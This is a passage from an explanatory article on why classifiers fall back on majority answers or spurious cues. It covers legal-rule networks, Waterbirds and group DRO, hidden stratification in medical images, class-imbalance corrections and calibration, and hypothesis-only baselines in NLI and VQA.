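Steging and colleagues also used a real law, the part of the Dutch civil code that determines when someone must repair damage they have caused. One requirement is that the act can be imputed to the person, either because it results from their fault or because it results from a cause for which the law or common opinion makes them answerable. The researchers reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 combinations. Of these, 112 create a duty to repair.

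Networks trained on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair, scored between 98.2% and 99.0% on an ordinary test. The imputability test contains the 128 combinations that meet every other requirement. Since any of the three grounds makes an act imputable, seven of the eight ways of combining them lead to liability, and always answering "liable" scores 87.5%. (The paper's formulas swap the names of the imputability and unlawfulness conditions, but the sizes of its test sets match the statute.)

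The networks with one, two and three hidden layers scored 91.2%, 94.4% and 91.5%, only a few points above the constant answer. According to Steging and colleagues, the networks were right whenever the act was imputable, so all their errors were on the 16 non-imputable cases. These accuracies imply that they wrongly found liability in about 70%, 45% and 68% of the non-imputable cases. For the network with three hidden layers, Steging and colleagues report a higher error rate of 87.5%, based on its average output, but that rate is incompatible with its reported accuracy. Even with an error rate of 68%, this network's balanced accuracy is only 66%, against 50% for a constant answer.

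The training sample contained very few cases that could have taught the networks otherwise. Of the 912 combinations without a duty to repair, 16 fail on imputability alone, so a sample with 250 no-duty cases would include about four of them. These cases are just as rare in the ordinary test, so a network that always found liability in them would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered nearly every combination, scored between 99.5% and 100% on imputability.

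### Later tests by the same group

Engineers often use explanation tools to check which inputs matter to a classifier. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two of these tools, SHAP and LIME, to the welfare networks. For a network trained on 2,400 original-type cases, SHAP revealed the problem by giving distance about as much weight as the irrelevant values. For one trained on 50,000, it gave distance and patient type high weights, although the network scored only 64% on the distance test. Such a tool can show that a network uses an input without showing whether the network uses it correctly.

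*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij) tested networks on artificial cases about the right to a fair trial. The networks trained on 5,000 cases, with verdicts that depended on five legal issues. Their Matthews correlation was 0.995 on an ordinary test, but 0.931 and 0.949 on dedicated tests of the two most complex issues. Training on cases in which at most one issue failed raised the two dedicated scores to 0.983 and 0.991 and slightly improved the ordinary score. The benefit was largest with small training sets, but it disappeared when the researchers corrupted more than about 40% of the facts.

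In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025), the group then tested language models available in 2024, which newer ones have since overtaken. In each puzzle, one witness makes a claim, a second calls the first a liar, a third calls the second a liar, and so on. The claim stands if the number of witnesses is odd. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 72% of these puzzles correctly. It did well with odd numbers of witnesses and poorly with even numbers from four upwards, because it tended to believe the first witness. A reasoning model, o1-preview, correctly answered all 75 of the puzzles it received.

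On branching versions of the puzzle, where "no" is correct 91% of the time, the best of six models scored 86.8%. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, its answers were less accurate than always answering "no", but they clearly showed some skill, with a Matthews correlation of 0.49.

### Worst-group accuracy

Nobody can write down the full rule for recognising a bird in a photograph, so engineers can't build a separate test for each part of it. But if they suspect that a classifier relies on a particular cue, they can group the test cases by combination of label and cue and measure accuracy in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups.

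The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The 4,795 training images divide roughly as follows:

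| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbird | 180 | 3,500 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of such images right. Its balanced accuracy is also 95%, so correcting for class imbalance doesn't reveal the problem. But it gives the same answer for every image with the same background, so on each background it gets either all the waterbirds or all the landbirds wrong, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Any other rule that depends only on the cue, including the majority predictor, also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

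Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network pretrained on other photographs. After 300 passes through the training data, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The gap was wider for a network that classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the cue, which scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. It was narrower on natural language inference, with negation words as the cue, where average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

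A worst-group accuracy of 60% means that the network used the birds to some extent. After one pass through the training data, it hardly used them. Its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a classifier that uses only the background.

The pictures contained enough evidence for the network to do much better. Sagawa and colleagues also trained it with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. After one pass through the training data, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% and average accuracy was 93.2%. Group DRO worked only if training stopped early or included a strong penalty on large weights. Without either, the network fitted its training images almost perfectly, which left almost no loss to reduce in any group, and worst-group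 accuracy stayed at 41.1%.

### Groups hidden inside a label

In medicine, the groups that matter may not be labelled in the data. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and need different treatment. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets like these, on which a classifier may do badly without anyone noticing.

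One of their examples is a network that detected hip fractures on pelvic X-rays, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of those in one uncommon location and 90.0% of the subtle ones. It missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. Doctors may also need the most help with subtle fractures, since obvious ones are easy to see without software.

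Such gaps also had causes other than rarity. Another network sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. The figure was 0.98 for images showing metal implants, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Implants are easy to see, whereas degenerative changes are subtle, and only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were originally labeled abnormal.

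A low score in a subgroup doesn't show that a classifier ignored evidence, because some fractures are barely visible to anyone. Sagawa and colleagues could rule out weak evidence as the cause of a low score by training the same network to do better on the same pictures. For subtle fractures, the equivalent check would be whether radiologists or another network can find more of them in the same images.

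### How much a small group can show

A subgroup score also needs to be measured on enough cases. If the true error rate in a group is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate consistent with an error-free test at 95% confidence. For 20 cases it is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so a classifier that made no mistakes on 20 patients could still be wrong for one patient in seven. Showing that the error rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 cases without an error.

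Random sampling rarely supplies 299 examples of a rare case. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a test set of 1,000 images with the same mix would contain about 12 of them, and collecting 299 would take more than 25,000 images. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each type of bird equal numbers of both backgrounds in the test set, which they could do because they made the images themselves. A hospital can only collect images of a rare fracture from patients who have one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list only 38 subtle fractures, and with so few, a measured miss rate of 10% is compatible with a true miss rate between about 4% and 24%.

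Looking at many small groups creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% everywhere and an auditor divides the test data into 20 groups of 20 cases. The chance that a particular group contains three or more errors is 7.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 groups does is 79%. The auditor would then report a worst group with an error rate of 15% or more, although the true rate is the same for every group. An auditor can guard against this by using one set of cases to choose the groups and another to measure their error rates.

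### Searching for failing groups

All of these checks require someone to name the group. Hospital records include age and sex but not every image property that might mislead a network, so researchers have tried to automatically find the groups on which a network fails.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering to group cases with similar features, taking the features that a network computes just before its answer. They then looked for two clusters with very different error rates. On chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, the clusters largely separated patients with a chest drain from those without, a difference that a radiologist had already found to affect accuracy. On the limb X-rays, the method failed to separate out cases with implants or cases with degenerative disease.

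Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a newer method called DOMINO. It describes each image using features from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, together with the audited classifier's predicted probabilities. It then fits a statistical model that sorts the images into groups. They removed the correct labels from this step so that a hospital could also sort new images whose diagnoses it doesn't yet know, and set the number of groups to 15.

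They first planted two artificial marks in chest X-rays, each correlated with the disease label, and treated only one as known. Sorting by the known mark missed the much larger accuracy gaps that the other mark caused. DOMINO, which had no information about either mark, found groups that matched those gaps.

In a test on 22,281 real chest X-rays, the classifier had to recognise an enlarged heart. DOMINO repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while accuracy on most groups was around 90%. Sorting the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group with accuracy that low. In a set of skin lesions, DOMINO found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant ones on which the classifier was right 5% of the time, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant.

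The planted marks are the stronger evidence because the researchers knew the true groups. With the real images, DOMINO can produce weak groups simply because it uses the classifier's own probabilities. If it gathers cases to which the classifier assigns a probability of about 50%, accuracy in that group will be near 50% even if the classifier is well calibrated. Where malignancy is rare, a group of lesions that the classifier labels malignant will be mostly false positives. The skin groups shared visible features such as size and colour, which suggests that the probabilities alone did not produce them. The chest groups matched none of the recorded attributes well, so a doctor would have to look at the images to work out what those in each group have in common.

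Clustering a network's own features has another weakness, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls a paradox. Training pushes a network to discard variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If those differences cause the errors, the features may no longer contain the information needed to find the errors. Clustering a separate network's features, such as CLIP's, reduces this risk, but they may lack the information too.

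Other tools test whether a classifier relies on an attribute the auditor already suspects. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the image regions that most influence the audited classifier with those that most influence a second network trained to predict an attribute such as sex. If the two networks rank the regions similarly, the classifier may be relying on that attribute, even where people can't see it in the image. But the auditor needs to have the attribute on record.

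*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for protecting weak groups during training typically assume that someone has already identified those groups. These methods can still help when the identification is imprecise. In one experiment on hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO labels for wearing lipstick instead of gender, along with four attributes chosen as distractions. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

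## The view that the classifier does what it was asked

Many statisticians think a classifier that gives nearly every case the most common answer is working correctly. Its designers chose accuracy as the target, or left the threshold at 50%, and under those choices the most common answer is often the right one. On this view, the designers should change the target or the threshold, not the training.

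### Informative evidence, same answer

The argument relies on Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To update the odds on new evidence, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is in positive cases than in negative ones.

If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the odds that a patient has it are 1/19 before the X-ray is considered. Suppose the X-ray shows a shadow that is ten times more likely in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. The odds become 10/19, and the probability of pneumonia rises from 5% to 10/29, or about 34%. "No pneumonia" is still correct for 66% of patients with the shadow. A classifier maximizes accuracy by choosing the most likely label for each input, so it should answer "no pneumonia" here. Only evidence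 with a likelihood ratio above 19 can change that answer. If only 1% of patients had pneumonia, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) produced majority predictors this way in simulations for *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The simulated inputs were informative enough for an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.75. But when only 1% of patients had the disease, the median model identified none of those patients at a threshold of 50%.

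### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the best rule for cases where they are not. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and let correct answers cost nothing. Answering "positive" then costs (1 − p)F on average, and answering "negative" costs pM. "Positive" is the cheaper answer when

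p > F/(F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is the usual 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the patient with a 34% chance of pneumonia counts as positive. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank may sensibly refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

The threshold can matter a lot, as the blood test from the opening section shows. Of the 100 people who tested high, 30 had the disease, as did 20 of the other 900. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss, always answering "negative" gives a total penalty of 50 × 19 = 950. Always answering "positive" also gives 950, one for each healthy person. A classifier that makes full use of the test, with a threshold of 5%, produces 70 false alarms and 20 misses, for a total penalty of 70 + 20 × 19 = 450.

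Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% also raises the classifier's balanced accuracy from 50% to 76%. Balanced accuracy gives the 50 positive cases as much total weight as the 950 negative ones, so each positive case counts 19 times as much as a negative one. The best threshold is therefore again 5%. In general, the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy equals the prevalence.

### Moving from one prevalence to another

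A hospital may train a classifier where a share b of patients is positive and use it where the share is b′. Elkan proved how the probabilities should change, on the assumption that positive cases look the same in both places and so do negative ones. The likelihood ratio of each input then stays the same, and only the starting odds differ:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

Solving for the new probability gives

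p′ = b′p(1 − b) / [b′p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)(1 − b′)].

The patient with a 34% chance of pneumonia at a prevalence of 5% would have a 91% chance at a prevalence of 50%, because the odds rise from 10/19 to 10. The conversion never changes how patients are ranked, since a higher p always gives a higher p′.

Elkan used this result to show what balancing a training set does. To make a learning method with a 50% threshold behave as if its threshold were 5%, an engineer should multiply the number of negative training cases by 1/19, which turns 950 into 50. In theory, then, training on balanced data with a 50% threshold gives the same answers as training on the original data with a 5% threshold. Elkan recommended the original data, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

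With many labels, the same correction is called logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020. The engineer subtracts the logarithm of each label's training frequency from that label's logit, the network's raw score for it, and picks the label with the highest result. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this from Bayes' rule and shows that it minimizes the balanced error, which is one minus the balanced accuracy. With two labels and 5% positives, the adjustment raises the positive score relative to the negative one by ln 19, or 2.94, which cancels the output bias of −2.94 that lets a network match the label marginal.

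The correction can be large. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common snake species and 5 of the rarest, so the correction raises the rarest species' score by 7.2 relative to the most common species' score. Engineers can instead add the log frequencies to the scores during training and leave them out afterwards for the same purpose.

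Logit adjustment makes Elkan's assumption that each label's inputs look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this is doubtful for rare labels, since a few training images can't represent the variety a classifier will meet. A trained network's average prediction may also differ from the label frequencies. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore corrects using the average prediction instead, which raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in twelve comparisons on two image collections.

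Engineers can also correct for the same imbalance twice by mistake. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports results on 100 kinds of image, with the most common appearing 100 times as often as the rarest. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rare labels from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

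### What balancing does to the probabilities

Balancing the training data is still very common. Random oversampling duplicates positive cases, and random undersampling discards negative ones. SMOTE, introduced in 2002, creates artificial positive cases, each at a random point between a real positive case and one of its nearest positive neighbours. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper.

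If the conversion formula is right, balancing should inflate every prediction by multiplying its odds by (1 − b)/b, which adds ln((1 − b)/b) to the log-odds. Van den Goorbergh's group measured this inflation with the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds for the predictions to match the observed outcomes on average. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk.

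The group compared uncorrected models with models trained after each kind of balancing, in 24 scenarios with 2,000 simulated training sets each. They also used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, about 20% of them malignant. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, including one on coronary artery disease. The table lists the logistic regression results beside the formula's values.

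| Data | Share positive | Expected intercept after balancing | Measured intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.15 |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, all the intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.15. In these models, the change in prevalence accounts for nearly all of the overestimation.

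Balancing the data did not improve the models' ranking of cases. In the simulations, the median AUC of the uncorrected models was never lower than that of the balanced ones. On the ovarian data, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected logistic model correctly classified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19% had much the same effect as balancing the data. With either change, 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and 74% to 78% of benign ones were correctly classified. But balancing also made the predicted probabilities far too high, while lowering the threshold did not change them.

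Such inflation matters when a doctor reads the probability. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model for which Sanderson and colleagues gave each suicide 124 times the weight of any other case. By the conversion formula, such weighting would turn a true risk of 1% into a predicted risk of 56%.

### Other learning methods and recent replies

Results are less uniform for methods other than logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios and compared 30 combinations of learning method and correction. Balancing again led to overestimated risk in almost every combination. They found the same when they predicted deaths among 34,098 intensive-care patients.

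But balancing sometimes improved the ranking. With 2% of cases positive, undersampling raised the AUC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82, but lowered that of XGBoost from 0.82 to 0.79. The conversion formula can't explain these changes, because it preserves the order of cases. The imbalance must have affected what the support vector machines and random forests learned, as well as where the threshold fell. Still, the unbalanced data contained enough information for an AUC of 0.84, which logistic regression reached in the same scenario without any correction.

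Andersen and colleagues found one similar exception. When a random forest predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised its squared error from 0.016 to 0.118. Across all ten datasets, AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the balancing method. The researchers tested only full balancing, so a milder correction might do less damage.

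*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives a more favourable account of SMOTE. On five public datasets with two kinds of tree-based model, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.061, and AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867. Recalibration, which fits a correction to the model's outputs on held-out data, cut the gap to 0.021. These results are evidence that SMOTE doesn't always ruin probabilities. However, four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 negative cases per positive one, so SMOTE could inflate their predicted probabilities only slightly. AUC also fell to 0.848 after recalibration, which removed the improvement in ranking.

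Undersampling did far worse in the same experiments, especially on a dataset with 70 negative cases per positive one, where the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set that remained, because another balanced sample of about 50 cases did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed prevalence.

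Both sides agree that the conversion formula doesn't always correct the distortion that resampling causes in the predicted probabilities. Liu found that it fails after SMOTE, because the artificial cases change what positive cases look like as well as how many there are. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that it can also fail for random forests after undersampling. The forests' average prediction varied with the number of inputs considered at each split, a setting unrelated to prevalence.

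In their survey, Intharah and colleagues largely agree with the statisticians. In papers that propose a new variant of SMOTE, the variant beats the original in 79% of the comparisons with a clear winner. In independent studies, the gains shrink when the learning method is strong and the threshold is well chosen. For tabular data, Intharah and colleagues recommend testing any new variant against class weights and a tuned threshold, and reporting calibration. Anyone who needs trustworthy probabilities should start with the original data, and balance the classes only if that improves the ranking on held-out cases.

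### Calibration within groups

The statisticians' argument also applies to cues. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that a classifier with a low enough loss must be nearly calibrated within each group, even if nobody designs it to be, so its average prediction in each group is close to the prevalence in that group.

Their theorem compares the classifier with the best possible predictor that sees both the input and the group. If e is the difference between their average squared errors, the calibration gap, averaged over all cases, is at most 4√e. Within a group that makes up a share s of the population, it is at most 2√(e/s), so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. For example, if e is 0.0001, the overall gap is at most 4 percentage points, but the limit for a group with 6% of the cases is about 8 points.

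The researchers checked this with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The predictions were close to calibrated for men and women and for different races, even when the model didn't receive the attribute in question. This requires enough data, a flexible enough model and other inputs from which the model can roughly infer the group.

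Using a cue can therefore be the correct response to the training objective. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 75% of the images from A and 0.5% of those from B show pneumonia. If a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 10 appears on an image from each, the probability of pneumonia is 97% at A and 5% at B. A classifier that ignored the hospital would have a higher loss, at least while the hospitals keep sending the same mix of patients.

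But good calibration doesn't show that a classifier uses what the image shows of the lungs. A classifier that predicts the hospital's prevalence for every image is perfectly calibrated within each hospital, yet Liu and colleagues call it "pathological". Their theorem shows that a low enough loss guarantees calibration, but the reverse isn't true.

### When the input settles the answer

The statisticians' argument requires that the input leave some doubt about the label. If the input fully determines the label, the likelihood ratio is either infinite or zero, so the probability is 100% or 0% at any prevalence strictly between those values. The correct label is then the best answer under accuracy, cross-entropy or any loss function that penalizes mistakes. A classifier that gives the common answer when the input determines a different one has failed to meet the objective its designers set.

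A new threshold cannot always repair the failure, because it can only separate cases that have different outputs. The classifier that detects only the hospital gives all 60 images from A a probability of 75%, so every threshold treats the 45 sick patients and the 15 healthy ones alike. On the ovarian data, by contrast, lowering the threshold more than doubled the share of malignant tumours caught. Engineers can therefore test whether any threshold beats a constant answer within a group. If none does, the classifier's output contains no usable ranking of the cases in that group, and the fault arises before the threshold is applied.

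Sometimes training for accuracy destroys the ranking. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and many learning methods then prune the questions that don't reduce errors. In the blood-test example, the majority answer is "negative" in both the high and the low group, so the question about the test doesn't reduce errors and pruning would remove it. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, often prunes a tree to a single node when all labels but one are rare. Every case then gets the same probability, so no threshold can separate them. The statisticians' diagnosis still holds, since the designers pruned for accuracy, but the remedy has to include changing the learning method.

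The welfare-benefit networks are a harder case for this view. A known rule determined the correct answer to every claim, and half of the training claimants were eligible, yet the networks ignored the distance to the hospital. A defender could reply that distance decided so few training claims that ignoring it barely raised the average loss. But that does not explain why training failed to remove the mistake, since the correct rule still had a lower loss and the networks had the inputs they needed to apply it.

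## The view that the data permit it

Only about one of the welfare networks' 2,400 training claims depended on distance alone. Researchers who blame datasets argue from facts like this. If a cue and the intended rule agree on every training example, a classifier that uses the cue has the same loss as one that uses the rule, so nothing in the data favours the rule. If they disagree on one example in two thousand, the data favour the rule only slightly. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, concluded that "supervised models will exploit shortcuts in the data for gaming the benchmark" whenever they exist.

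### Answering from the second sentence alone

The usual evidence for this view is a partial-input baseline. An engineer deletes all but one part of the input from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with the majority predictor's. Because the model is new, this tests the dataset rather than an existing classifier, which an engineer would test by blanking its input.

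In natural language inference, the label depends on how the premise and the hypothesis relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the majority predictor scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the majority predictor.

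The way people wrote the sentences explains most of this. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

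Workers seem to have followed these examples. For true sentences they used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". For possible ones they added a purpose or a detail, which made the sentences longer. For false ones they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. But no single word explains much of the score. Of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI, the most common appeared in only 3.2% of contradictions, so fastText must have combined many small cues.

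In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same test with a neural network on ten datasets. The table shows its accuracy in percent, alongside the best result published at the time for models that used both sentences.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
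| SNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | templates about participants in an event | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | a text-generating program | 57.3 | 62.6 | none |
| FN+ | one word replaced in the premise | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| SICK | rules that altered existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
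| ADD-1 | an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced with a name or noun | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The relative gains over the majority rate were largest on datasets where workers wrote sentences to fit a label. On the last four datasets, the network gave every case the majority label.

A high score doesn't always come from careless writing. Many SPR hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", and anyone who knows what a campaign is can label the second without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as world knowledge, although such cases can't test whether a model uses the premise. On FN+, the network apparently detected bad grammar. Replacing a word had produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", which the premise does not entail. Of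 50 sampled hypotheses that the network correctly labelled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed".

### What the baseline leaves open

These results show that a model could do well on SNLI without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues went further and argued that the leading models of the time relied heavily on the hypothesis. They divided the SNLI test set into easy cases, which fastText got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy cases and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only the hypothesis, and used it as fastText did, would have got every hard case wrong. The score of 72.7% is therefore better evidence that the model used the premise than that it ignored it.

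Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They took SNLI test cases that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

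Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on ordinary SNLI, and it got about 73% of the 300 rewritten cases right. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The hypotheses in those cases still contained the added details typical of neutral sentences, which may have misled the model. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring part of the input, but does not prove that they are.

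A low score from a partial-input baseline does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with a cue that no model can detect from the premise or the hypothesis alone. They added a code word, A, C or E, to each premise and another, B, D or F, to each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral and A with F means contradiction, and the pattern rotates for C and E. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't reveal the label by itself. A model that receives both sentences can label every example correctly from the code words alone.

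They also looked for such cues in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, so with one extra word it solved 15% of the cases the first model had missed. In one of these, BERT identified a contradiction from the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", which a person couldn't have done. People in photographs tend to smile at cameras, so in the training data similar sentences about crying children had often contradicted captions that mentioned one.

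The baseline and its limits also matter for newer benchmarks that ask a model to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures in one widely used collection. For the rest, annotators followed a convention that usually marked the point where the agent gave up. On one set of 34 failed runs, a rule based only on a step's position could reach 88%. On the confirmed steps alone, such rules did little better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests the models as well as the labels by moving a cue within a run while leaving the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

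### Answering questions about a picture without the picture

In visual question answering, a classifier receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer, usually from a list of a thousand or more. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined the first version of VQA, the most popular dataset. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they usually asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

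Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question. If they had only made "yes" and "no" equally common overall, the opening words of a question would still have predicted its answer. They showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. Other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that uses only the question must get at least one answer in such a pair wrong.

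The second version was more balanced, but not completely. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph, for instance because every banana was yellow. For about 9%, the new answer was the same as the old one. If each question had a single correct answer, a model that used only the question could therefore still get about 60% right.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data so that the common training answers would fail on the test. They grouped questions by opening words and answer, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the" with the answer "white" went into training, the test had questions with the same opening but other answers. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained and tested on the same version.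 One of them, MCB, had won a 2016 competition on the original dataset.

| Model | VQA, version 1 | VQA, version 2 | VQA-CP, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each opening | 35.1 | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Question and image, simple model | 54.4 | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Question and image, MCB | 61.0 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Balancing the pairs reduced the question-only score by only five points, but it made models somewhat more sensitive to the image. One model that Goyal and colleagues tested gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs after training on the first version and in 49.4% after training on the second. After training on the second version, it answered both correctly in only 17.7% of pairs.

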